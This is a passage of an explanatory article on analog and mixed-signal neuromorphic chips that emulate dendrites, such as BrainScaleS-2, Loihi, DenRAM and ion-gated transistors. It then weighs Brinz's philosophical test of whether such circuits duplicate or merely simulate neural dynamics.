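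Suppose the two-compartment neuron has a plateau threshold of 15 mV above rest, a plateau voltage of 60 mV, a plateau conductance ten times the leak and a plateau duration of 40 microseconds. All voltages are in the neuron's original millivolts. A steady apical current equivalent to 200 pA raises the apical compartment to 13.3 mV and the soma to 6.7 mV without triggering a plateau. At 300 pA, the apical voltage reaches 15 mV after about 11.3 microseconds and triggers a plateau, which drives the apical compartment towards 60 mV and the soma towards 30 mV. The soma's voltage therefore rises 4.5 times as far with 50% more current. If the input stops during the plateau, the two voltages fall no further than 57.1 mV and 28.6 mV before the timer runs out.

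On the chip, a digital counter fixes the plateau's duration in advance, whereas a plateau in a biological dendrite lasts as long as the currents through open channels outweigh the leak. As Schemmel and colleagues acknowledge, their circuit responds only to voltage, while an NMDA receptor also needs glutamate, whose concentration affects how long a real plateau lasts. The circuit has no calcium either, so a "calcium" compartment differs from an "NMDA" compartment only in its settings and its place in the neuron.

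The sodium-like spike is the more serious simplification for theories about layer 5 cells. In a real cell, the upswing of the spike travels back into the dendrite, but the chip's circuit leaves out the upswing. After the membrane crosses the threshold, it falls to the reset voltage, so with the usual settings a somatic spike lowers the dendrite's voltage through the resistor instead of raising it.

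The experimenter can get around this by setting the reset voltage high, so that the soma raises its neighbours' voltage after it fires, or by letting the somatic stimulus raise the dendrite's voltage before the reset. Schemmel and colleagues suggest a third option, sending the soma's digital spike to a synapse on the dendritic compartment. This would work much like the equivalent arrangement on the first Loihi chip.

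### Where the analog part ends

Currents connect the compartments of a neuron, but every spike leaves the neuron's circuit as a digital event. A router on the chip passes it to the synapses of the receiving neurons or sends it off the chip for recording. In Schemmel and colleagues' design, up to 64 sending neurons share the input line of one row of synapses, so the spikes on that line travel one at a time even though the neurons run simultaneously.

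Each synapse stores its weight as a 6-bit number, which allows 64 strengths. The experimenter sets the leak and coupling conductances through converters with 10 bits of resolution, and these settings stay constant unless rewritten. The membrane voltages vary continuously, but the connections vary in discrete steps.

Learning uses both analog and digital circuits. An analog sensor in each synapse measures how closely its input spikes precede or follow the neuron's own spikes. Two small processors on the chip read these measurements as numbers, along with the current weights, and run a program that calculates new weights. They can also change a synapse's stored address, which connects it to a different sending neuron, or alter a neuron's settings, such as plateau duration. Schemmel and colleagues propose using plateaus as the learning signal. A single input among thousands has little effect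 on whether the soma fires, but a plateau needs only about 10 to 50 active synapses on one branch, so the inputs that caused it are easier to identify.

A separate programmable chip, with its own clock, delivers the input spikes and commands at times accurate to about 10 nanoseconds.

### From simulated transistors to measured neurons

Before the chip existed, Schemmel and colleagues digitally simulated its analog circuits using the manufacturer's transistor data. The simulation, of four compartments with eight synapses each, gave the first evidence that the circuits could imitate a pyramidal cell. When one compartment received a strong enough input, it fired and reset, and its neighbour's voltage followed passively through the resistor. Plateaus of 9, 30 and 70 microseconds raised the neighbouring compartment's voltage for as long as they lasted. In a further test, a soma-like compartment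 fired in response to single synaptic inputs only while its neighbour was in a plateau.

They then arranged the compartments like a layer 5 cell. One compartment had NMDA settings, the next had calcium settings and the last was a soma with sodium settings. A synaptic input to the NMDA compartment produced a small voltage rise that weakened on its way to the soma. A 1.5 microampere current pulse into the soma produced one spike. When both inputs arrived, the NMDA and calcium compartments crossed their thresholds and the soma fired a burst.

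This reproduces the pattern that Larkum and colleagues found in rat cells, but Schemmel and colleagues chose the settings to get that result and did not match the timing to the biology. The simulation shows that the circuit can detect the coincidence, but not how much of the rat cell's behaviour it would reproduce with settings measured in the cell.

Aamir and colleagues repeated the test on a prototype chip with 32 neurons and 32 synapses per neuron. They first sent a synaptic input into one end of a passive chain. The pulse shrank from compartment to compartment, and adjusting the resistors changed how far it travelled.

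The active neuron consisted of four circuits, which served as a soma, a proximal dendrite (near the soma) and a distal dendrite (far from it). The dendrites could produce plateaus about three times as long as the soma's refractory period. To count as a success, the neuron had to respond to a somatic input with exactly one spike in the soma and none in the distal dendrite, to a distal input with no spikes, and to both together with a dendritic plateau and a somatic burst.

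To find working settings, the researchers varied the firing thresholds of the soma and distal dendrite and repeated the sweep ten times. Only a narrow range of thresholds gave the right behaviour, but it did so reliably. With settings from the middle of that range, 59 of 60 recordings had the expected shape. This is good evidence that a real voltage on one capacitor can determine how the soma responds to its own input. However, the experiment tested only one neuron on one chip, and because the working range is narrow, a modest drift in a threshold could abolish the effect.

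Kaiser, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022), in *Emulating Dendritic Computing Paradigms on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, moved from the prototype to BrainScaleS-2 itself and built three kinds of neuron. In the first, synaptic pulses spread passively between compartments. In the second, a dendritic branch responded to inputs that arrived close together in space and time. The third reproduced the burst of layer 5 cells, called BAC firing (backpropagation-activated calcium spike firing). The paper's highlights attribute the BAC result to current that flows in both directions between compartments. Current can't flow both ways through the joins on the first Loihi chip.

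### Why two runs and two chips differ

Unlike Loihi, BrainScaleS-2 is not exactly repeatable, because its circuits differ from one another and each one varies from run to run.

The differences between circuits come from device mismatch and persist from run to run. Aamir and colleagues measured the adaptation time constant in 31 circuits with the same settings and found a clear spread, wider when the circuits used very small control currents. Some apparent differences come from the recording equipment. In their passive chain, the compartments seemed to rest at different voltages partly because the read-out amplifiers had different offsets, so the team subtracted each compartment's baseline before comparing the pulses.

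Calibration compensates for much of the mismatch. To calibrate the membrane time constant, for instance, the group's software pushes a neuron away from rest, fits an exponential curve to the decaying voltage and adjusts the leak's control current, repeating this until the time constant is close enough to the target. According to Müller and colleagues, calibrating all the neurons for a simple integrate-and-fire model takes a few minutes from an outside computer. The chip's own processors take about half a minute and can calibrate many chips at once, but they use less direct measurements. For example, they can set the leak voltage above the firing threshold, so that the neuron fires without input, and infer the time constant from its firing rate.

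The result is specific to one chip, because the same raw settings on another chip produce a neuron with slightly different conductances and thresholds. Calibrating each chip separately can make the two neurons similar but not identical.

Calibration does not remove noise within a circuit. Thermal noise alone makes the voltage on a 2.36 pF capacitor fluctuate by about 0.04 mV at room temperature, and the connected amplifiers add more. Stock and colleagues measured the total effect by repeating an experiment 1,000 times with the same settings. They sent a pulse down a chain of five compartments and calculated the chain's length constant, the distance over which the pulse's peak falls to about 37% of its starting value. Averaged over ten pulses per run, the length constant was 1.07 compartments with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 2%. Results from single pulses varied about three times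 as much.

Variations of a few per cent have little effect on a passive dendrite, but near a threshold they can determine whether a plateau occurs. That could explain the one recording in 60 that deviated in Aamir and colleagues' test.

Temperature is another source of change. For the transistor behind the exponential term, Aamir and colleagues give the current as

I_D = I₀ e^((V_GS − V_th)/(n U_T))

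Here V_GS is the voltage at the transistor's gate, V_th is its switching threshold and n is a constant of the device. U_T is the thermal voltage, which is proportional to absolute temperature. It is about 25.9 mV at 27 °C and 3.3% higher at 37 °C. With n = 1.3, a typical value, that increase in U_T raises the current of a transistor 200 mV below its threshold by about a fifth, ignoring temperature's effects on I₀ and V_th. A calibration is therefore most accurate near the temperature at which the software ran it. Temperature also affects biological neurons, by changing the speed of their ion channels, but it may not affect them in the same way.

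### Fitting a dendrite to the chip and using it

Calibration gives a neuron the requested conductances, but a researcher may not know which conductances reproduce a measured dendrite. Take a long passive chain with a steady current into one end. In each compartment, the current that arrives from one neighbour must equal the current that leaks away plus the current that passes on. If every compartment has a fraction r of its predecessor's voltage, this balance gives

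r + 1/r = 2 + gL/gc

Only the ratio of coupling to leak, gc/gL, affects r, and a larger ratio makes r larger. If gL and gc both double, the voltage falls off along the chain exactly as before.

Stock and colleagues met the same ambiguity with brief pulses on the chip. They first tried a grid of leak and coupling settings and found a curve of combinations with the same length constant. They then used a genetic algorithm. It starts from 50 random pairs, measures each on the chip, keeps the best and makes new candidates by mixing and altering good ones. In ten runs of 30 generations, it always found settings close to the target curve, usually within about five generations. When they also required the right pulse height in the first compartment, the solutions clustered around the original settings. The method also worked when they varied nine conductances separately, but it needed more generations.

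The search algorithm passed its five best candidates unchanged to each new generation, so on a digital machine the best score would never get worse. On BrainScaleS-2 the best score fluctuated, because noise made the same settings give slightly different results each time.

Kaiser, Stock and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-based inference for model parameterization on analog neuromorphic hardware*, used a method that estimates a range of plausible settings instead of a single best one. They judge it promising for analog chips because it copes with variation between runs and with the limited ranges of the chips' settings. Janz (2025), in *Simulating Multi-Compartmental Neuron Morphologies with Gradient Support*, took a first step towards training multi-compartment neurons by gradient descent, which calculates how each setting affects the error and adjusts it to reduce that error. He simulated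 a neuron with an AdEx soma and two passive dendrites, aiming to run the chip inside the training loop later.

In *Sequence Learning with Analog Neuromorphic Multi-Compartment Neurons and On-Chip Structural STDP*, Dietrich, Spilger and colleagues (2025) built a network of multi-compartment neurons that learns sequences of symbols. It is a version of spiking hierarchical temporal memory, a model in which a dendritic plateau prepares a neuron to fire for a predicted symbol. The original model depended on exact spike times, which an analog chip cannot guarantee, so they wrote a learning rule that runs on the chip without them. The network learned its sequences reliably, in some cases faster than the simulated original. The original also needed artificial differences between its neurons, which the natural mismatch on BrainScaleS-2 could replace.

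Their network uses dendritic plateaus on analog hardware to predict the next input, a task that doesn't require the neurons to reproduce the bursts of layer 5 cells. In a poster, the Austrian research centre Pro2Future (2025) compared a similar neuron on Loihi 2 with the BrainScaleS-2 neuron of Dietrich and colleagues and with the simulated original. The Loihi 2 neuron's voltages behaved more like those on BrainScaleS-2 than those in the simulation, but they had no noise, so the researchers could treat the neuron in the same way as the simulated one. A programmer could bring the Loihi 2 neuron closer to the BrainScaleS-2 one by adding pseudo-random noise.

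## Dendrites built from other circuits and materials

BrainScaleS-2 runs about a thousand times faster than a cell and uses electrons to carry its signals, but a physical dendrite needs neither feature. Engineers have designed analog neurons that run at biological speed, dendritic delays made from memory devices, and transistors controlled by moving ions. However, some of the best-known results come from simulations of these circuits rather than from the circuits themselves.

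### The silicon neuron

The approach is older than Loihi and BrainScaleS-2. In *A silicon neuron*, Mahowald and Douglas (1991) described an analog integrated circuit whose transistor currents follow the ion currents that cause a nerve impulse and control how the cell keeps firing. The circuit ran in real time on little power, and many copies would fit on one chip. Mahowald and Douglas attributed its efficiency to the similarity between silicon and membrane that Mead observed.

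Mahowald and Douglas compared their circuit with a neuron from the neocortex. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophical paper on neuromorphic hardware, reproduces the two voltage traces. Each neuron received a current at the soma, and both responded with the same pattern of spikes. On the traces' voltage scales, 1 V in the silicon neuron corresponds to 100 mV in the cell.

The comparison provides little evidence about dendrites because the current went into the soma. Mannion and Kenyon describe later attempts to add dendrites. In one design, each unit has a transistor channel that supplies the leak and a capacitor in parallel, and a chain of these units forms a branch. The chain follows the cable equation only at small voltages. Engineers have used such branches to detect particular words in recorded speech. A more complex design also models the effects of calcium and sodium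 concentrations and uses them to generate the dendrite's voltage.

### Two branches at biological speed

A chip that processes live sound or heartbeats needs time constants as long as the signals, which are hard to achieve in small analog circuits. Changing the voltage on a 1 pF capacitor by 26 mV over 100 ms takes a steady current of only 0.26 pA, about 90,000 times smaller than the current between compartments in the BrainScaleS-2 example.

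Cartiglia, Rubino and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic dendrites enable online learning in mixed-signal neuromorphic processing systems*, designed a chip for this slower regime. Their prototype has four neurons with 64 synapses each. Every neuron has a "sensory" branch, modelled on basal dendrites, and a "teacher" branch, modelled on apical ones. The sensory branch has 56 synapses with adjustable weights, 40 excitatory and 16 inhibitory. The teacher branch has eight synapses with fixed weights, and its input indicates how the neuron ought to respond. The soma follows

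τ dI_soma/dt = −I_soma + I_sensory + I_teach

where τ is the soma's time constant and each I is a current. The current in each branch jumps when a spike arrives and then decays.

Unlike the compartment equation, this one contains no difference between neighbouring voltages. The currents vary continuously, as they do on BrainScaleS-2, but the branches drive the soma and it doesn't act back on them, as in the joins on the first Loihi chip. An analog circuit can therefore lack the two-way coupling of a real dendrite.

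The branches are there for learning. Whenever a spike arrives at a sensory synapse, a circuit calculates an error,

err = α(I_teach − I_sensory)|I_teach|

where α is the learning rate. If the teacher branch is silent, the error is zero and the weights stay as they are. Otherwise the weight should change so as to bring the sensory current closer to the teacher current. The weights have only 4 bits, too few for small corrections, so the chip makes the corrections at random. It generates a 6-bit pseudo-random number, converts it to a current, and moves the weight by one step only if the error is larger. An error a quarter as large as the random number's range therefore changes the weight on about a quarter of input spikes. Changes become rarer as the neuron approaches the right response. The "stochastic" part of the design is this learning step; the branches respond to their inputs in a regular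 way.

Cartiglia and colleagues had the chip manufactured but report only simulated results. In a circuit simulation of one neuron, a positive teacher signal strengthened the excitatory synapses, and a negative signal from 0.3 seconds onwards weakened them again. In a separate software simulation, a network of 10 neurons with 784 inputs recognised handwritten digits with more than 85% accuracy, compared with 91% for the same network with 32-bit weights and a standard training method. The prototype is too small to run the digit test. The simulations support the learning rule, but they don't show how well it works despite device mismatch on a real chip.

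### Delays from resistive memory

A dendrite can recognise the timing of its inputs by delaying some of them, as in the sound-localisation example. In *DenRAM*, D'Agostino, Moro and colleagues (2024) built such delays from resistive memory, a type of memristor, which is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. A voltage pulse changes the resistance of a thin oxide layer, and the layer keeps the new resistance without power.

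Each synapse contains two of these devices. An input spike empties a capacitor of about 400 fF that normally rests at 0.6 V, and the capacitor refills through the first device. When its voltage reaches 0.25 V, a threshold circuit sends out a delayed pulse. The second device sets how much current this pulse delivers to the soma. If R is the resistance of the first device and C the capacitance, the voltage during refilling is

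V(t) = 0.6(1 − e^(−t/RC))

and it reaches 0.25 V after about 0.54 RC. A delay of 22 ms then requires a resistance of around 100 gigaohms.

To get resistances this high, D'Agostino and colleagues left the delay devices in their original state. Manufacturers normally apply a first voltage pulse that forms a conducting filament through the oxide, and without it the resistance is at its highest. The drawback is that the delays are random. In 71 circuits they ranged from 8 to 58 ms, with a mean of 22 ms. The design uses this spread by sending each input through many circuits and adjusting the weights to favour the useful delays. On BrainScaleS-2, by contrast, calibration is mostly used to remove such differences.

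The team tested this on a fabricated chip with three branches of 64 circuits and one output neuron. Two inputs spiked about 60 ms apart. One circuit on the first branch delayed its spike by 58 ms, so the two signals reached the neuron almost together. In measurements with a high weight on that circuit, the neuron responded more weakly when the second spike came earlier or later. Dendrites also use this time scale.

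The resemblance to a dendrite is otherwise limited. All 64 circuits in a DenRAM branch receive the same input, whereas a living branch receives many different ones. The circuits' delays don't depend on position, and their signals don't affect one another on the way to the soma. The branches also don't combine inputs nonlinearly, so DenRAM has no counterpart to an NMDA spike or a plateau. *Power-efficient neural network with artificial dendrites* (2020) describes this function as critical to dendrites and missing from artificial neural networks. D'Agostino and colleagues leave it for future work.

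The figures for DenRAM's performance on practical tasks come from simulations based on the measured devices. With eight delays per branch, it detected abnormal heartbeats with 95.3% accuracy and used an estimated 5.3 nW, a fifth of the power of a recurrent network with the same accuracy. The simulation drew its delays from the measured distribution, so the fabricated circuits should be able to produce the delays this task needs. On spoken digits, with 10% noise on the weights, DenRAM reached 87.5% accuracy and a recurrent network with as many adjustable weights reached 69.6%. That result needed an average delay of 500 ms, but the longest delay the team measured was 58 ms.

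For longer delays, D'Agostino and colleagues propose ferroelectric tunnel junctions, in which electrons tunnel through a very thin layer whose electrical polarisation sets the resistance. That resistance can exceed a gigaohm even after programming. Better control of it would let the network learn its delays as well as its weights. DenRAM itself contains no ferroelectric parts.

### Dendrites with moving ions

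In a living dendrite, ions carry the current, and they also diffuse. Mannion and Kenyon point out that diffusion creates a second kind of compartment, because ions that enter at one place become too dilute to have an effect further along the branch. Many synapses sit on spines, small protrusions joined to the branch by necks about 140 nanometres wide, which slow diffusion further. Different ions also spread at different rates, so a stretch of dendrite might be one compartment for one ion and several for another. Electrons in a wire do not form compartments in this way.

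*Neuromorphic Dendritic Computation with Silent Synapses for Visual Motion Perception* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes the "dendristor", a device that uses ions for part of the signal. The dendristor extends an earlier device, a silicon nanowire transistor covered with a film containing mobile ions. A voltage pulse on an electrode, called a gate, shifts the ions, which changes the current through the nanowire. The ions take time to return, so the device retains a trace of recent input. The dendristor has several gates at different distances from the nanowire. Each gate represents a synapse, and each film-covered transistor represents a dendritic branch.

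Because the gates on a branch share a film, one input alters the effect of another. When two gates on the same branch received 9 V pulses, the current rose by more than the sum of the two separate responses, and with 20 V pulses it rose by less than the sum. Responses to inputs on different branches added up, because the transistors feed their currents into a common wire. Recordings from pyramidal cells show a similar contrast between inputs on the same branch and inputs on different ones, though the response within a branch exceeds the sum by more in the cells.

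Baek and colleagues also modelled silent synapses, which have only NMDA receptors and respond only when their branch is already active. Adding them made the model more selective for the direction in which inputs moved along a branch. *Nature Electronics* published the work in June 2024. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua scientists invent a neuromorphic dendritic network computation model*, a network of these units could detect movement in three dimensions.

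All the dendristor's results come from a circuit simulator. The team checked the model against a real transistor, but only with a single input, so the interactions between synapses remain predictions. The simulated device is also much slower than a biological dendrite. Each pulse lasted 250 ms, and the current built up over a 300-second train of pulses, whereas an NMDA spike is over within 100 ms. The input furthest from the nanowire raised the current most, which is the opposite of what happens in a passive dendrite.

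Other groups are making dendrites from related devices. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Solidum alginate gated oxide dendritic transistor for spatiotemporal arithmetic application*, control a transistor through alginate, a substance found in seaweed. *Energy-efficient artificial pyramidal neuron dendrites for visual information inference* describes an array of neurons, synapses and dendrites. Multiple gates set the dendrites' thresholds, which lets the array process images without activating every neuron.

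Ion movement alone doesn't reproduce the chemistry of a dendrite, where transmitters open channels and calcium triggers further reactions. The nearest example of such chemistry in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* is a synapse that Keene and colleagues built in 2020. They connected an organic electronic device directly to cells that release dopamine, and the dopamine changed the strength of the connection. Its chemistry depends on living cells, which would matter to accounts of consciousness that require living material.

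### Fitting a circuit to a living cell

Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, tried to match a circuit to individual living neurons. Their aim was medical, since an implant that responds as a healthy neuron does might take over the work of a damaged one. This resembles the thought experiment in which chips replace a brain's neurons one by one.

Their circuit contains a block for each type of ion channel. As the membrane voltage rises, the fraction of open channels follows an S-shaped curve, with some delay. A small capacitor holds a delayed copy of the voltage, and a pair of transistors turns this copy into a current along a similar curve. Many channels also close again after opening, so a second pair of transistors produces a current that the circuit subtracts from the first.

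This design can rely only partly on the physics that transistors share with ion channels. The S-curve of a transistor pair is about 71 mV wide, a width fixed by the temperature and the manufacturing process. The circuit stretches the cell's range of −100 to +45 mV to 0 to 1.8 V, so 71 mV on the chip corresponds to less than 6 mV in the cell. The curves of real channels vary in width by type. To imitate them, the researchers summed several curves with staggered thresholds, and nine were enough to fit the measured curve of one potassium channel.

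They first tested the method on a fabricated chip with three currents (sodium, potassium and leak). From 600 ms of the chip's voltage, a fitting program recovered the best-determined settings to within 4% of their true values. The fitted equations predicted the chip's later behaviour well, apart from small errors in spike timing.

Next they recorded from neurons in slices of rat brain while injecting irregular currents at the soma. The neurons included a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus and a brain-stem cell that helps control breathing. They fitted the circuit's equations to a little under a second of each recording and predicted the responses to other currents. Across 60 current patterns, the predicted voltage agreed with the recorded one to 94–97%. The agreement in spike timing was much lower. The coincidence factor, which counts spikes that occur at nearly the same time in both traces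 and corrects for chance, was 29% and 43% in two tests of the hippocampal cell, and 71% and 56% in two tests of the brain-stem cell.

The two measures can differ this much because spikes are brief. The voltage score is 100% minus the root-mean-square error as a percentage of the full voltage range, which is 145 mV in the cell. Suppose a neuron fires five times a second, with spikes 100 mV high and 1 ms wide. A model that never fired but matched everything else would have an error of 100 × √0.005 ≈ 7.1 mV and still score 95%. The coincidence factor is therefore the better test of whether a replacement neuron would send the right signals to other cells.

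Some of the mismatch comes from the living cells, because random voltage fluctuations shift the timing of their spikes even under a constant current. When the researchers fitted the circuit's equations to a noise-free mathematical neuron instead, the coincidence factors were 97% and 91%.

The predictions for the rat cells came from solving the circuit's equations in Python, so they are simulations of a circuit that would emulate the cell. The strongest hardware evidence is the test on the three-current chip.

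The model also has only one compartment. Abu-Hassan and colleagues left out two types of channel, including a calcium channel, because these sit mainly in the apical dendrites and the experiments injected current at the soma. They acknowledge that modelling dendritic input would require a second compartment. The model in this section that most closely matches living cells therefore omits the part of the neuron that is central to dendritic theories of consciousness.

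### Comparison with a living dendrite

None of the five main systems has reproduced the burst that a layer 5 cell fires when apical input coincides with a somatic spike. BrainScaleS-2 remains closer to that mechanism, despite its speed. The table compares the five with a living dendrite but does not cover how well each one works.

| System | Voltage | Ions carry signal | Biological time scale | Branching geometry | Chemistry |
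|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon neuron | Yes, ten times larger | No | Yes | Tested at the soma only | No |
| Stochastic-dendrite chip | No, currents represent the branches | No | Yes, by design | Two branches, with no effect of soma on branch | No |
| DenRAM | Only inside each delay circuit | No | Yes, delays of 8–58 ms | Separate branches, but no position along them | No |
| Dendristor (simulated) | Yes, with pulses of several volts | Partly, in the film | No, response builds up over minutes | Several branches, with position along each | No |
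| Solid-state neuron | Yes, about 12 times larger | No | Yes | None, one compartment | No |

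## Having a dynamic and representing it

A voltage on a capacitor has more in common with a dendrite than a number in memory does. In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, published in the peer-reviewed philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2026, Johannes Brinz proposes a test for how much a circuit must share with a dendrite to have the dendrite's dynamics rather than just represent them. The test bears on a long-running dispute. David Chalmers has argued that replacing a person's neurons one by one with digital chips would leave their experience unchanged, and Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that a true replacement for a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate of it.

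Philosophers often contrast simulating a brain with duplicating it, but Brinz found no well-developed account of what a duplicate is. In 1980 John Searle wrote of machines with the same causal powers as a brain. Taken literally, this standard is too strict, because a system with every causal power of a Chinese speaker's brain would also have that person's memories and emotions. Brinz requires a duplicate to share only the causal powers relevant to the phenomenon in question, which he identifies using a scientific model.

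### Simulations and duplicates

On this account, a model consists of mathematics and an interpretation. The mathematics consists of variables and rules for how they change. The interpretation links each variable to a measurable property of something in the world and each rule to a causal process. The same mathematics can therefore belong to different models. Kepler's equations describe planets moving under gravity, and physicists have also used them to describe the electron in a hydrogen atom, which moves under electrical attraction.

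A system simulates a target, relative to a model of that target, if the system's measurable properties map onto the model's mathematical states. A duplicate has to meet three conditions:

1. Its measurable properties are isomorphic to the model's states, which means that they correspond one to one and preserve the structure.
2. They are the same properties as in the model's interpretation.
3. They change through the same causal processes as in the model's interpretation.

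Brinz illustrates this with a model of a forest fire on a grid. Each square is empty or holds an unburned or burning tree. At every step, fire spreads from burning trees to their neighbours, and the burning trees disappear. A laptop running the model stores each square as a pattern of charge in memory, so it simulates the fire, but nothing burns. Students could also play the model out with candles on a chessboard, lighting and removing them according to the rules. The candles do burn, but the fire spreads because the students light them. If the students instead set out matches close enough to ignite each other and light the middle one, the fire spreads by itself, and the matches duplicate the forest fire relative to this model.

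A brain is a more demanding target. The example in the paper is a 2008 model by Izhikevich and Edelman with a million spiking neurons and half a billion synapses, which they ran on 60 processors. To duplicate the model's target, a system would need vast numbers of parts with a neuron's capacitance, voltage and current. The parts would have to spike, work by ion transport and connect in the right way, through synapses that depend on dopamine and enzymes and change over short and long periods. According to Brinz, existing devices appear to meet nearly all of these criteria separately, but no neuromorphic computer comes close to meeting them all at once.

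### Duplicating a computation

Perhaps a machine needs only the brain's computations and not its chemistry. Computations are medium-independent, meaning they can be described without mentioning any particular material. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and engineers can build one with voltages or with magnets. Brinz therefore relaxes the test, letting any measurable property stand for a variable and any physical process drive the changes. By this test, the magnetic gate performs the same computation as the electronic one.

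The looser test still rules some systems out. If a variable rises by half, the property that stands for it must rise by half too. The parts must also be arranged as the model specifies. For example, a one-tape Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) can calculate everything a two-tape machine can, but it doesn't duplicate the two-tape machine because it lacks the second tape.

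Artificial neural networks illustrate the difference. Each unit has an activation, which depends on the activations of the units that feed it and on the weights of the connections. Schaffland and Schöning built a tiny network out of wooden levers, strings and pulleys, in which the displacement of a lever is its activation and the position of a pulley is a weight. Brinz counts this machine as a duplicate. A laptop running the same network only simulates it, because the laptop typically stores each activation as a pattern of 32 charged or uncharged capacitors, and no quantity in that pattern rises and falls in step with the activation.

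### The two chips under both tests

Brinz lists Loihi among digital systems and BrainScaleS-2 among analog or mixed-signal ones, but he doesn't apply the tests to either. We can do so with the two-compartment neuron from earlier sections. With 300 pA flowing into its apical compartment, the apical voltage passes through 12.7 and then 12.8 mV above rest about 8 ms after the current starts. If a Loihi programmer lets one unit stand for 0.1 mV, the chip represents these voltages in ordinary binary as 01111111 (127) and 10000000 (128). The simulated voltage rises by 0.8%, while in memory all eight bits flip and the number of 1s drops from seven to one. On BrainScaleS-2, with 10 mV on the chip for each millivolt in the neuron, the apical capacitor gains about 15,000 electrons' worth of charge and its voltage rises from 127 to 128 mV above rest. This is a physical rise of the same 0.8%.

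Loihi therefore fails the looser test at the first requirement, while BrainScaleS-2 passes the test for this neuron. On BrainScaleS-2, each voltage in the equations is the voltage across a capacitor, and the coupling conductance is that of a physical resistor, which carries charge whenever the two voltages differ. A 10-bit number sets the conductance, but the conductance is a measurable property of the circuit.

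The requirement about arrangement also counts against Loihi. The joins on the first chip leave out the soma's effect on the dendrite. A program on Loihi 2 could restore it, but Brinz has a more general argument, which draws on work by the philosopher Kohár. In a digital simulation, the memory cells for two connected neurons are in no closer causal contact than the cells for two unconnected ones. The same is true of the compartments in a core of the first Loihi, because one circuit updates all of them, up to 1,024, in turn, whether or not the program couples them.

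BrainScaleS-2 does worse once the neuron has synapses, because their weights are also part of the model and the chip stores them as 6-bit numbers. When a weight rises by about 3%, from 31 to 32, all six stored bits change, from 011111 to 100000. Each spike does produce a current pulse with an amplitude proportional to the weight, but the pulse lasts 4 nanoseconds, and between spikes the weight exists only as bits. Brinz wants components that represent the weights directly, and he considers memristors good candidates because their resistance can vary in proportion to a weight. DenRAM, the resistive-memory circuit from the previous section, would do better on this point, although it has no coupled compartments.

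Duplicating a living neuron is a harder test. Brinz takes the causal processes behind Izhikevich and Edelman's neuron equations to include voltage-gated ion channels and ion gradients. Neither chip has these, so neither duplicates a neuron in that sense. A simpler interpretation of the compartment equation would include only charge, capacitance and currents that flow down voltage differences. Under it, the passive neuron on BrainScaleS-2 has the right kind of property and the right kind of process, but Loihi still has neither.

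Even then, the quantities differ in size. No two natural systems match exactly, so Brinz allows a margin of error within which measurements on the duplicate must agree with those on the target. Taken literally, this rules out BrainScaleS-2, because its apical capacitor settles 200 mV above rest within microseconds, while the dendrite it models settles 20 mV above rest within milliseconds. The chip qualifies only if voltage and time can be rescaled. Rescaling seems reasonable for a current through a resistor, but allowing it is a further decision, and anyone who ties consciousness to events lasting tens or hundreds of milliseconds would have a reason to reject it.

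Plateau potentials are a harder case for BrainScaleS-2, because the voltage is real but a digital counter, not the balance of currents, determines when the plateau ends. This resembles the chessboard with the candles, where real flames went out because a student removed them. The passive coupling between compartments is closer to the matches. A single neuron on BrainScaleS-2 can therefore pass the strict test, on a generous reading, for its passive coupling but fail it for its plateau potentials, which matter most to dendritic theories of consciousness.

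### How well the account holds up

Brinz considers the objection that whether one thing duplicates another should not depend on anybody's model. He replies that nobody needs to write the model down. A lazy student who plays with matches on a chessboard duplicates a forest fire just as much as a conscientious student who writes down the model. Brinz adds that every simulation is relative to a model, and so are duplicates of the heart. An artificial heart of metal and ceramic duplicates a real one relative to models of fluid flow. A heart printed from human tissue duplicates it relative to anatomical models, even though it cannot do a heart's work.

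This is a good defence of the definition, but it is less helpful with consciousness. A chip presumably is or isn't conscious, regardless of which model someone has in mind. The definition of a duplicate gives no reason to prefer the interpretation with ion channels to the one without them, so applying the test requires a theory of which properties and processes consciousness depends on. Such a theory would already answer most of the question. Brinz doesn't offer one. He suggests that duplicating the brain's computations may be enough for many cognitive faculties, but leaves open whether consciousness is among them.

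Relying on models could also make duplication too easy. If a fire in Germany duplicates a fire in Portugal under a model that ignores everything except trees and flames, then perhaps Germany duplicates Portugal. Brinz answers that something models a target only if people can use it to draw conclusions about that target, and they can't use the fire model to draw conclusions about countries. This answer works, and it limits what a success on BrainScaleS-2 would mean. Two coupled capacitors may duplicate the passive dynamics of a cell, but nobody can use the two-compartment equations to draw conclusions about a whole brain, so the chip would not have duplicated one.

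The objection from temperature is more serious. No single molecule has a temperature, yet temperature is a real property of a gas. Perhaps "representing 12.8 mV" is likewise a real, higher-level property of eight memory cells. Brinz accepts higher-level properties, but he argues that temperatures have an objective order, which Celsius and Fahrenheit label in different ways, while bit patterns have no order of their own. Under another code, a pattern that now stands for a small number could stand for a large one.

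That is convincing for a block of memory on a shelf, but less so for a running chip. Loihi's circuits add bit patterns, shrink them by a fixed fraction and compare them with a threshold, so the patterns are not interchangeable. An experimenter who knew nothing of the programmer's code could rank them by raising the threshold step by step and noting the order in which they stopped making the compartment spike. That ranking would be a fact about the chip, so the stored values do have an objective order, although it comes from what the circuits do with the patterns and not from any quantity the patterns contain.

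Brinz's second defence is that the parts of a simulation lack the right causal contact with each other. He is right that the wiring on a Loihi core does not distinguish coupled compartments from uncoupled ones. But if someone changed the number for the apical voltage, the number for the soma it feeds would change on the next update, and the number for an unrelated neuron would not. By that standard, the program puts coupled compartments in closer contact than uncoupled ones. The objection to the looser test succeeds if this kind of dependence is enough, and fails if the connection has to be visible in the wiring.

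The last objection draws on Chalmers's view that virtual objects are real. If so, a simulated neuron might be a virtual duplicate with a virtual voltage. Brinz points out that even Chalmers grants that virtual properties differ from the physical ones they mirror, so a virtual voltage fails the strict test when the model requires voltage. For the looser test, Brinz adds that it is disputed whether virtual events cause anything, and that a computer's calculations do not determine which virtual objects exist. The same grid program could be a virtual fire or a virtual epidemic. This last point seems weak against a test that ignores the medium. If an electronic gate and a magnetic one count as the same computation, it shouldn't matter whether the virtual things are trees or patients, as long as they change in the right pattern.

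### The rock that computes everything

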